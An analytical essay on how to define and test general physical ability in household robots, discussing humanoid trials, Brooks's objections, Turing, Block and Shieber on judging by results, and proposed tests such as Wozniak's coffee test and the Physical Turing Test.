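Physical Intelligence had put robots running its π0.5 model in new homes more than a year earlier. The robots, which were arms on a wheeled base, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, again with no training in the test homes. *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, a technical commentary on the model, counts three homes in that test and cautions that success in them does not mean the robots would succeed everywhere. The arithmetic for surprise tasks supports this caution. If a robot works in three out of three randomly chosen homes, the 95% lower bound on the share of homes where it would work is only 37%. For 30 out of 30, the bound would be 90%.

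GigaAI's SeeLight S1 needed much more preparation, spending nearly a month in the apartment where it then served breakfast. At that rate, preparing a robot for 30 homes one after another would take more than two years. The apartment counts as a familiar home on the scale of settings, and the breakfast shows what the robot could do after long preparation. Helix 2.5 and π0.5 did different jobs, so nobody can rank the three robots by skill, but the two American models clearly faced the harder test of working in a new home on the first day.

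The complaints that Shen and Du collected from users of robot housekeeping services were mainly about speed, with a single garment often taking over ten minutes. Those users were not describing the SeeLight trial, but their experience is a useful check on it because customers, unlike a company, don't choose which breakfast to show. Most of those robots would have failed to meet Figure's limit of three minutes per towel.

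### Why build a robot like a person?

People made doors, stairs and tools to fit their own bodies. A robot with roughly the same height, reach and hands could therefore use all of them, and a household would need one machine instead of possibly dozens. Brooks quotes Figure's chief executive describing a choice between millions of types of robot and "one humanoid robot with a general interface". An employer could also give the humanoid a person's job without rearranging the workplace.

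腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* relays the argument that a wheeled robot needs enough open floor to move and turn, whereas a humanoid can step sideways between a bed and the wall and lean over to reach the far pillow.

The last argument for a human shape is that it lets a robot copy people more directly, and there are far more recordings of people doing housework than of robots doing it. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes training a model to walk through cluttered homes using only video filmed from people's own viewpoint, with no robot demonstrations. When told "Go water the plants," the robot could then find its way to them, but the result covers only the walking.

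Physical Intelligence argues that building robots to resemble people can make human data easier to use, but that such methods tend to sacrifice generality for better transfer. Its own π0.7 model folded T-shirts with industrial arms that look nothing like a person's.

### Brooks's objections and the replies

Brooks does not oppose humanoids in general. His MIT group began building one in 1992, and a company he later founded sold thousands of them. He now makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, as Figure does. He accepts that a humanoid that could do any manual job would be enormously useful, but he calls expecting one within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

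Brooks's main objection to learning dexterity from video is that video leaves out touch. People constantly adjust their grip using the many sensors in their hands. Video records where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed, so a network can't get that information from it. Enthusiasts reply that neural networks learned speech, images and language from raw data, so they should be able to learn dexterity too. Brooks answers that the data was not raw. In speech recognition, for example, engineers first converted the sound into a form that keeps what the human ear needs, then trained the network on it.

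Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, both of which feed into the program that moves its whole body. According to The Decoder, the fingertips detect a force equal to the weight of about three grams, and the robot has taken a single pill out of a box and pushed 5 millilitres from a syringe. With these sensors, Figure has answered the complaint that robots have no sense of touch at all. But the demonstrations give little evidence of reliability, and the phone videos in Index still contain no record of force.

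The 30-home trial is the best evidence against Brooks, because it suggests that robots can learn something useful from watching people. But it didn't test the skills he doubts most. He quotes Benjie Holson as saying that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force, no feeling in the fingers and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Figure counted a towel as well folded if its corners met to within an inch, or 2.5 centimetres. Helix 2.5 therefore succeeded at the kind of task that both men already thought possible without touch. Fastening a zip or a shirt button would be a better test of their claim.

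Brooks's second objection is that none of the many hands engineers have built with jointed fingers has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. He also says that videos of humanlike hands each show a single task, and that the skill does not carry over to other tasks. He cited Holson's fifteen household challenges, which he thought any eight-year-old could do, as evidence of how far robots had to go.

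The rapid success at those challenges that Scientific American reported counts against Brooks's pessimism about dexterity. It doesn't help the case for humanoids much, though, because Physical Intelligence's robots managed with simple pincers, so a robot may not need five fingers to work in a kitchen. (Brooks and Holson work together closely, as Brooks discloses, so their agreement about what robots lack should not count as two independent opinions.)

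The third objection is that two-legged robots fall over. Brooks says engineers still have problems to solve before it is safe to stand near one that is walking. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright when somebody cuts the power, but a standing humanoid may collapse. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres as it falls, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly ten metres. Holson's worry about sudden movements also applies, since the robot may hit someone as it moves to regain its balance.

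Figure used more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments to train the controller that keeps Helix 02 upright, and the robot balances on one leg in the bedroom demonstration. Such training should make falls less frequent, but it won't reduce the force of a fall. Figure's success rate doesn't measure this danger, because it counts a safety intervention and a badly folded towel each as one failure, so a home test needs to report falls separately.

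### Arms on a wheeled base

Many developers avoid the problem by putting two arms on a wheeled base, often with a body that moves up and down. Such a robot can use human tools and reach human shelves without balancing. It can also carry a heavy battery near the floor, which makes it steadier. Wheeled robots controlled by π0.5 have cleaned bedrooms, so wheels evidently work on at least some ordinary floors.

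For a flat without steps, this design looks like the better one at present. It can't handle stairs or narrow gaps, but the robot stays standing if its software crashes. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoid robots" in fifteen years, but he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. If he is right, the argument about shape may end with people using "humanoid" for robots that aren't human-shaped.

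The definition requires no particular body shape, so a machine with four legs and three arms could qualify. But many bodies could not do the tasks.

| Task | What the body has to do | Bodies that could do it | Bodies that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to first base | Cover 27.4 metres of dirt in five or six seconds without hitting anyone | Two legs, four legs, or fast wheels with good grip | A slow base built for smooth floors |
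| Carry a suitcase upstairs | Lift itself and the load about 18 centimetres at every step | Two legs, four legs or suitable tracks | Small wheels alone |
| Close the zip | Pinch a tab a few millimetres wide and pull while holding the fabric steady | Two narrow pincers, or a hand with fingers | A single suction cup |

None of the three tasks requires a human body. Together they require a machine that is fast outdoors, can climb indoors and has a delicate grip. People have all three abilities, which is the sensible part of the case for humanoids, although a four-legged robot with two good arms might have them too. A robot that can hold the bat only after somebody fits a special handle fails the condition that the tools be unaltered.

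A robot's body limits its coverage in ways that better software can't fix. If a quarter of a household's jobs involve the stairs, a robot on ordinary wheels can cover at most 75% of the jobs, and carrying it upstairs counts as outside help. But if the house already has a stairlift for a grandparent, the robot may ride it, because nobody installed it for the robot.

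## Why the definition ignores how the robot works

The definition doesn't prescribe a robot's software any more than the shape of its body. The reason is a short argument:

1. A capability is what a system can bring about in stated conditions.
2. Systems that work differently inside can bring about the same results.
3. So no particular inner workings are part of having the capability.

Suppose two robots load the same dishwashers equally fast, break equally few plates, and would do equally well with any other crockery. One runs a single neural network, and the other calculates each movement using geometry. If a capability is defined by the results a system can achieve, both robots have the same capability.

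The claim that different mechanisms can produce the same results implies only that no single mechanism is necessary. Someone could accept it and still disqualify robots that work in certain ways, such as by merely replaying stored movements. Most of the disagreement concerns the claim about what a capability is, because that claim rules out such exclusions.

The word "can" in the definition also covers more than what the robot did on the day of the test. Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a machine may pass a test by accident or fail it for an unrelated reason. A robot with a flat battery fails every task, even if it could do them all once charged. Having the capability is therefore different from passing the test, which is why testers need dozens of surprise tasks.

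The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A cold has a hidden cause, a germ, so a child can cough and complain without having one. Fluency has no such hidden cause, so if Pietro has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence is more like a cold or like fluency. Packing suitcases is clearly like fluency, since a robot that packs every suitcase it encounters can't be faking the ability.

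### Turing and the capabilities principle

Judging a machine by its results goes back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator types questions to two hidden players and has to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when both players are people.

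Turing wanted to allow every engineering technique. He explicitly included machines that work, but whose builders cannot explain how because their methods were largely experimental. A modern robot policy fits this description fairly well, since nobody can say what each of its learned weights does.

Turing then restricted the game to digital computers. He justified this apparent rule about mechanism by arguing that any digital computer can imitate any other, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. Charles Babbage designed an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, so Turing concluded that electricity could not matter in theory. He estimated that Babbage's machine would have been about 100 times slower than the computer then running in Manchester. A delay like that would matter in baseball, but only because the robot would swing too late to hit the ball, which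 is a difference in what it can do.

Turing excluded physical ability from his test. He did not want to penalise "a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane", and his interrogator could not demand practical demonstrations. The functional definition applies his method to the physical abilities he left out.

This change of subject reduces one weakness of his game, its reliance on a human judge. Block observes that judges may be prejudiced against a machine's style or too easily fooled. He cites a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge can easily check whether a plate is in the rack, so gullibility matters much less, although somebody still has to grade how neatly a robot folds a shirt.

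Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) give the modern statement of the principle in *Position*. They reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The first of their six principles is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for judging its impact.

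Morris and colleagues reject consciousness as a requirement for AGI because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. They also see no need for an AGI to work like a brain, since today's language models succeed without learning as people do. They were not defining robots, and they hold that an AGI need not do physical tasks. But their reasons apply to robots at least as well, because physical results, such as a folded towel, are easier to measure than thoughts.

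Some current definitions specify the mechanism. Anthropic's definition of agents requires large language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition, quoted in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A robot that cleaned a kitchen without a language model could be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, however well it cleaned. A definition tied to one technology can also go out of date when engineers find another.

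A definition that ignores how the robot works can still be hard to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Morris and colleagues describe what future benchmarks should be like but supply no test that anyone could run. The same objection would apply to a definition of robot ability that did not specify the tasks, the reference human and the number of attempts.

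### Four ways to control a robot

Engineers already build robots that do similar jobs in very different ways. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a single vision-language-action model. Humanoids often have three layers instead. A general model interprets the request, a vision-language-action model turns the result into commands, and a fast controller coordinates the body.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) removes the middle layer. GPT-6 Astra chooses directly from a library of skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer. Each skill takes a target and reports the result, so Astra can change its plan after a failure. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards.

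Before starting work, the robot explores the room with cameras and a laser scanner. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which helps it reason about things out of sight. Huh and colleagues used no training data from the kitchen where they filmed the robot. The videos of its two tasks show that the design can work, but they don't show how often it does.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) reports measurements of a related design. In its system, Pigey, a general model controls two existing methods for moving a robot arm. One is π0.5, with its weights unchanged. The other is a geometric planner, based on a system called TiPToP, that calculates where to grip an object and how to move it without hitting anything.

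The general model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the real-robot tests, looks at the camera images and picks a short goal, such as putting the red cup on the plate. It uses the planner for rigid objects and π0.5 for soft ones, then checks the result. Even if the planner reports success, a grasp counts only if a sensor shows that the gripper is holding something. After two failed grasps, Pigey switches to π0.5. When someone asked for a doll that was out of sight, Pigey guessed that it was under a box, moved the box and found it.

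Galanti and colleagues tried 30 tabletop tasks five times each. The last three columns count the successes.

| Type of task | Attempts | π0.5 alone | TiPToP alone | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Using general knowledge | 20 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Choosing by a condition | 20 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Several steps | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Judging positions and sizes | 20 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
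| Obstacles and safety | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Recovery from errors | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Long memory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All tasks | 150 | 25 (17%) | 73 (49%) | 146 (97%) |

The three systems work differently, but all of them usually managed simple pick and place. Someone who saw only the doll in the bowl at the end would struggle to tell which system had put it there.

The results differ on the harder tasks. Galanti and colleagues say that π0.5 made almost the same movement whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup. They attribute the gap to the lack of a supervising loop, but π0.5 also lacked the grasp planner that Pigey had. TiPToP, which uses its own general model to interpret instructions, already succeeded in 37 of the 40 attempts that required general knowledge or choosing by a condition, so the loop added little there. The loop helped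 most clearly with obstacles, recovery and memory, where the other two systems almost always failed.

How a robot works strongly affects what it can do. One system using the π0.5 weights succeeds 17% of the time, while another using the same weights succeeds 97% of the time. Robocurve's controls similarly changed how often Astra could stand up a bottle. The definition accounts for these differences by scoring the whole system.

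### When supervision makes a robot worse

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a general model in charge does not benefit every robot policy, although Pigey's results might suggest that it would. The study tested language models on a simulated robot arm with 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When models had to choose each gripper movement themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of their attempts, depending on the model.

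Berman and colleagues then added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement. The language model could accept, edit or replace each proposal. All the language models did much better with this help, but every combination did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, did worse as a supervisor than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

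However, several of the combinations did better than MolmoAct on three new tasks that MolmoAct alone could not do at all. The combination with Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of these tasks. Each model made only 36 attempts at them, so its exact success rate is uncertain.

Pigey and Anthropic's arm both put a general model above a trained policy. One important difference is that Pigey's general model sets short goals and never edits the movements. The robots, policies and tasks also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a tester who knew only the design they share could not have predicted whether the general model's supervision would help or harm.

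In their tests of legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model chose its next movement. Balancing in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and current models make between 0.2 and 0.4. Pausing is a sensible way to estimate what faster models might do. But a system that can balance only if the simulation pauses for each decision does not yet have the capability to balance, because a real robot would keep falling while the model decided.

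### Block's look-up machine

Block makes the best-known argument for looking inside a machine. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He holds that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, but he does not require the processing to resemble ours. If we met Martians who behaved just like us, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny their intelligence because their minds worked differently.

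Shieber describes Block's example of a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything an interrogator could type, at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. Each reply is what a fictional Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but it only looks up its replies, so any intelligence in the conversation is Bertha's.

A robot could in principle work the same way, with a table that lists the next movement for every possible history of sensor readings. If its sensors supply just 100 bits ten times a second, they supply 100 × 10 × 60 = 60,000 bits in a minute, so the table needs 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries to cover every possible one-minute history. Even if each of the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe could store a whole entry, they could hold a table for only 266 bits of sensor readings, or about a quarter of a second.

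A hundred bits is also very little. A single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with eight bits per pixel, takes 80,000.

The table would be too large even if real scenes changed so smoothly and predictably that most of these histories never occurred. If only one bit in each reading were unpredictable, a minute would involve 600 bits, and the table would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries. A table covering just 27 seconds would fill the universe, and a person takes about 15 minutes to pack a suitcase.

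A table that used only the current reading would be much smaller, with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. At one carbon atom per entry, it would weigh around 25 tonnes. But the robot would forget each plate as soon as the plate left the camera's view.

Shieber bases his reply to Block on this growth. He concedes that the machine is conceivable, so passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but he points out that the machine has to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block considers this difficulty himself and amends the behavioural definition of intelligence to require sensible replies without exponential growth.

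Shieber argues that a test can establish this extra condition without examining the machine's internals. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner asks unpredictable questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. If storage has any physical limit, a long enough conversation will exhaust what a machine could have memorised. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014) uses the size of the machine's storage, how densely it packs information and how much information the conversation uses per second to calculate how long the machine could keep answering from memory. For the imaginary robot with one atom per entry, this is the quarter of a second calculated above.

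Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and allows that another argument might still show that the Turing test is inadequate. His reply also doesn't rule out a robot that stores a few thousand routines and replays the nearest match, since those routines would easily fit on an ordinary computer. Surprise tasks are a better defence against such a robot.

The functional definition does not depend on Shieber being right. Block is writing about intelligence, which he describes as something like "the possession of thought or reason". His example works only if the machine has a general capacity to hold conversations, because otherwise it would not show that this capacity can exist without intelligence. Likewise, a robot that could somehow store and use such a table for suitcases would be able to pack them, even though people could reasonably deny that it was intelligent or credit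 whoever had compiled the table. The ability would last only as long as the table, so a one-minute table would run out with most of the packing still to do.

In another example, more relevant to physical tasks, Block points out that a series of motions may count as throwing if it has one mental cause and as "a dance to get the ants off" if it has another. If he is right, we assume something about what is going on inside the agent even when we use an ordinary description such as "throwing".

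The definition avoids this difficulty by giving each task a condition for success. For a fielder, the condition might be that the ball reaches first base before the runner. A robot shaking off ants would manage this only by luck. If it got the ball there whenever the game required it, it would have the capability, regardless of what anyone called the movement. A few rules mention intention. For example, baseball forbids an infielder from dropping an easy catch on purpose to trap the runners. Umpires judge intention from what they see, as they already do with human players.

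### Buying skill with training data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection. The paper, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) cites, was an early attempt at a benchmark for general AI. Chollet argued that a high score on a task is poor evidence of generality, because developers with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill on that task. He preferred to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

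Suppose one robot learned to fold shirts from 10,000 hours of demonstrations, and another learned from a single afternoon of them. They fold equally well, but most people would expect the second to learn ironing faster, a difference the folding score doesn't show.

Testers don't need to look inside a robot to tell whether it has general ability or only a limited set of separate skills. Suppose a company has added 1,000 skills to its robot, one at a time, from a range of 10,000 equally weighted tasks, and none of these skills helps with any other task. The robot covers 10% of the range, so its chance of passing three surprise tasks in a row is one in 1,000. To do well, the company would have to add skills for most of the range, which would give its customers a robot that could do most of the tasks.

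Such a robot might still be bad at learning tasks outside the range. If that matters, testers can measure learning too, by giving each robot the same amount of preparation for a new task, such as one hour of demonstrations, and scoring the result. Morris and colleagues similarly treat the ability to learn new tasks as a requirement for generality.

The definition should depend only on what a robot can do, but a preparation budget would bring in the robot's history if it counted all past training. Suppose engineers copy the weights of the heavily trained shirt-folder into a second, identical body. The original needed 10,000 hours of data, while the copying takes a minute, so the two robots could get different verdicts even though they are identical.

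The budget avoids this by leaving out general training and counting only what people add after testers freeze the robot. From then on, the original and the copy need the same preparation for a new task and will do equally well after it. The budget then limits what people may do to the robot before testers score it, without restricting how the robot works.

This answers Chollet's objection for physical capability. He may still be right that efficient learning is a better measure of intelligence, but a household that wants its laundry folded doesn't need to settle that question.

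### A person at the controls

A robot with a hidden operator may produce the results needed to meet the definition. For example, 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO. According to Market Business News, 1X says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. Suppose NEO folds shirts perfectly whenever the expert steers it. If only the results matter, those shirts seem to count toward meeting the definition.

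Shirts that NEO and the expert fold together count as evidence of what the two can do as one system. They don't show that NEO can fold shirts by itself, just as a car getting through city traffic with a driver doesn't show that the car can drive itself. Testers therefore have to decide what the system includes before they can score it.

A critic could reply that this decision is really about mechanism. The definition counts Astra as part of HomeBody, although Astra runs in a data centre and sends its decisions over a network, as NEO's expert does. If Astra is allowed and the expert is not, the only difference seems to be whether a computer or a brain makes the decisions.

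The critic is right that the rule depends on something nobody can see in a folded shirt, but the rule only excludes people and leaves the machine free to work in any way. Turing made the same exception in his game. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, but he excluded "men born in the usual manner" from the machines. He admitted that the line was hard to draw, because biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell.

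The definition excludes human skill because people want to know how much machines can do without it. Morris and colleagues make the same exclusion. They classify Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes small jobs to people online, as "No AI", although it can handle a wide range of tasks.

The difference also affects the results when a company has many customers, because it can run more copies of a model by adding computers but has to hire more people to provide more expert help. If an expert costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours of help, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot.

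Testers can measure the expert's contribution by disconnecting the expert and repeating the test. If NEO's success rate at folding fell from 95% to 30%, most of the skill would have come from the expert. (Disconnecting Astra would stop HomeBody as well, so this test shows where the skill comes from, but not whether it should count.)

People can also help a robot in less direct ways.

| What the person does | How to count it |
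|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations before the robot was frozen | Part of its general training |
| Answers a question that any guest might ask, such as where the towels go | Part of the task |
| Watches but never steps in | No help |
| Stops the robot just before it drops a glass | A failed attempt |
| Tells the robot each step in turn | Outside help |
| Steers the arms | Outside help |

A company that offers remote help should publish two coverage figures, one for the robot alone and one for the robot with its experts. Only the first measures the robot's own ability, but a buyer who just wants clean shirts may care more about the second. Market Business News points out that owners also need to know when an operator connects and what the robot records.

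### What inspection is good for

Looking inside a robot is often the best way to predict what it will do in untested conditions. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot using a camera image with a crosshair drawn on it. The model's written reasoning described a small rubbish bin ahead as out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The collision alone could have had many causes, but the reasoning suggests that the model failed to account for the robot's width, so one would expect the robot to clip door frames and table legs too.

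Inspection can also distinguish good judgement from luck. In the tests with MolmoAct, Berman and colleagues recorded how often each language model accepted a proposed movement unchanged. This is usually right on familiar tasks, so a model that accepts everything will look like a good supervisor. The older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals about as often on new tasks as on familiar ones, even though MolmoAct was failing on the new tasks, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer. Anyone who had seen that a model accepted proposals indiscriminately could have predicted trouble before trying it on a new task.

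Narrow training can leave similar signs. If an inspector finds a separate set of weights for each advertised task, or training data from only one kitchen, testers know to try other tasks and other kitchens. Failures there can confirm that the robot's abilities are narrow. Galanti and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, positions and goals of standard tasks. The model succeeded only 12.8% of the time, and they suspect it had fitted its training examples too closely.

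Inspection is most valuable for safety, because serious accidents should be too rare to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes a serious accident in fewer than one job in 10,000, testers would need to watch about 30,000 jobs in a row without a serious accident. At 40 jobs a day, this would take one robot about two years, and any change to its software would mean starting again. But an engineer who shows that the motors cannot press hard enough to break a finger rules out that injury for every job, including those nobody thought to test.

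Quartey (2026) argues in his Brown University doctoral thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, that greater capability does not by itself provide this kind of assurance. In one example, a robot must carry a red book from a table to a sofa without entering a certain part of the room. A policy learned from demonstrations may do this well, but it gives only weak guarantees about what will happen next time. Quartey's LIMP system turns the spoken request into explicit constraints that a person can check before the robot moves. Another of his systems, PACTS, predicts each movement and its effect, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan when something goes wrong.

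These guarantees depend on the robot's model of the world being right. If its map puts the forbidden area a metre too far to the left, the robot may enter the real area even though its plan avoids the mapped one. Inspection therefore complements physical tests but can't replace them.

The mechanism is still not part of the capability. If the robot must stay out of one part of the room, that requirement belongs in the task's success condition, and inspecting the robot is a way to learn whether it will meet it. Morris and colleagues suggest in a footnote that research into how neural networks work may produce measures relevant to future definitions of AGI. For physical ability, such measures would be better used as evidence of what a robot can do than as part of the definition. If an inspector found that a robot relied on a thousand separate routines, testers would have good reason to doubt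 that it could pack an unfamiliar suitcase. But if it then packed every suitcase they gave it, their doubt would have turned out to be mistaken.

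## Other proposed tests of general physical ability

Some early predictions of general machine ability included both physical and mental tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Greasing a car and having a fight have little in common, so a machine that did everything on his list would have some claim to be general. Most later proposals instead use one demanding task, or a judge who has to guess whether a machine did the work.

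### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The best-known single task is making coffee. It comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Assembly Magazine reports that he also challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could do it in his own house in Silicon Valley. That would be easier because a team could study his kitchen beforehand.

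*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a research roadmap by Sam Adams, Itamar Arel and colleagues, gives detailed rules for a coffee-making test. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose occupant has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. It has to get someone to answer the door, explain itself, go in when invited, find the kitchen, coffee and equipment, learn how the householder likes their coffee, brew it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues also want it to react sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, and to know that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

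If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each of these eight steps 95% of the time would serve coffee in about 66% of homes. To reach 90% of homes, it would need to succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time.

Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old could pass the test in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice. They also consider it extremely difficult to cheat on, because programming the movements for every coffee maker in every kitchen would cost too much. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that can learn, and such a robot could learn any similar chore.

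This argument is only partly right today. Adams and colleagues were right that a robot needs broad learning before it can make coffee in strangers' kitchens, as Figure's comparison model suggests. But a company can start from a broadly trained model and still deliver a robot that does nothing except make coffee. Figure already did something similar when it gave Helix 2.5 a separate set of weights for towels.

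If the coffee robot succeeded in 59 randomly chosen homes in a row, with one attempt in each, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate in such homes would be 95%. That would be impressive, because the robot would have to find its way around unfamiliar houses, open unfamiliar cupboards and carry hot liquid past pets. It could probably learn to make tea with little extra training. But its success would be almost no evidence that it could iron a shirt, pack a suitcase or catch a ball.

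Failing the coffee test is also weak evidence that a robot lacks general physical ability, because a robot that can do 95% of household tasks may still be unable to make coffee.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, has proposed a broader kitchen test: working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. It is the only one of his five tests for AGI that requires a robot. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching tests to a definition, but doubt that passing all five would be sufficient for AGI. Cooking may also be insufficient as a test of general physical ability, because it takes many more skills than making coffee but doesn't involve others, such as running or folding a duvet.

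### Paid work and flat-pack furniture

Adams and colleagues describe the coffee test as a special case of the employment test, which comes from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. In a 2005 article in AI Magazine, he claimed that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. An obvious score is the share of paid jobs that machines can do, which is coverage measured over jobs instead of tasks.

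A separate machine for every job could score highly on the employment test without any of the machines being general. To avoid this, Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. The test then covers a wider range of work than the other tests with a definite task, and it requires the robot to learn. Testers could fairly give the robot the same training as a new employee, because no person can do thousands of jobs either, and people learn a job when they start it.

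The test still differs from the functional definition in two ways. First, employers can rearrange a workplace for a robot, as BMW did for Figure's robot, so doing a job doesn't show that a robot could work in an unaltered workplace. Second, much paid work is done at a desk. If 60% of paid tasks needed only a computer, software without a body could do "most" paid tasks.

A test of physical ability could count only manual jobs, though it is hard to decide which jobs are manual. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) takes 52 abilities from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and scores how closely each is related to 16 capabilities of robots. Spatial orientation scores highest, at 11.75 out of 16, and deductive reasoning scores 5.75, though O\*NET classifies both as cognitive. A removal worker needs spatial orientation as well as strength to get a sofa round a bend in the stairs.

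Testers would also have to decide whether a robot must already be doing the job. Morris and colleagues prefer to measure what a system could do, because laws or public unease may prevent a capable machine from being used. A robot that could do a hospital porter's job should get credit for that ability even if no hospital will use it.

The flat-pack furniture test is another single-task test, in which the machine has to build furniture from a box of parts and the printed instructions. It must interpret diagrams, keep track of a long sequence of steps and turn screws without stripping them. Robots are still far from doing this, judging by the Berkeley robot that held the planks of a shelf while a person drove the screws. But a company could train a robot on one manufacturer's parts until it could build the whole catalogue, and that robot might be unable to do anything else. The test also doesn't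 specify where the work takes place, and a clear bench with every part laid out is much easier than a bedroom floor with the bed in the way.

A test also needs a rule about tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes that people in a comparison should have the same tools as the machine. If the robot assembles furniture with an electric screwdriver, the person should have one too.

Adding more tasks helps but doesn't remove the problem. Adams and colleagues warn that developers can handle a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", meaning a set of specialised programs and a simple rule for choosing among them. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) raises the same worry about IQ tests, on which a collection of special-purpose algorithms might score respectably and be nearly useless for anything else. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also observes that somebody could always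 add another task to any list. Drawing surprise tasks from a published range deals with the first problem, but it deals with the second only by making testers specify where the range ends.

Adams and colleagues suggest a few dozen fairly broad tasks in a setting that the developers have not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. In the robot version, the machine would build with blocks, kick and throw balls, and act out roles. This would show more breadth than making coffee. However, they want the tasks to be closely interrelated, whereas the functional definition requires unrelated ones. They would also adapt the preschool to the robot's body.

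### Tests with a judge

Around 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, which extends Turing's test from typed conversation to physical behavior. To pass, a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in what it does among real objects and people, as well as in what it says. Since people can do an enormous variety of things, passing the full test would require a very wide range of abilities.

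A short version would be much easier to pass. A robot could hold a conversation, pour tea and refuse to lift anything, claiming a bad back. Many people would do the same, so the judge would have no reason to suspect a machine. A test of capability has to count a refusal to attempt a task as a failure.

Experiments with real robots have so far covered small parts of Harnad's test. *AI or Human?* (2025) describes a spoken Turing test with a robot that can find its way around, recognise people and objects, and handle things. It also cites earlier work on whether humanlike variability could help a humanoid pass a nonverbal test. Such variability might fool a judge, but it wouldn't enable the robot to do more tasks.

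Jim Fan of Nvidia proposed the Physical Turing Test in 2025. In his example, a homeowner leaves the house in a mess after a party and comes back to find it clean, with dinner on the table. The machine passes if the homeowner cannot tell from the result whether a person or a machine did the work. Fan's judge, unlike Harnad's, does not watch the robot, so the robot may have wheels or three arms and move in ways no person could.

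Testers who look only at the result, though, can't tell what produced it. A machine that only folds napkins would pass if napkin folding were the task, and a team of single-purpose machines could clean the house together. The owner also can't tell whether a remote operator steered the robot, as Tau Robotics' operators do in San Francisco. Testers would have to check for each of these separately.

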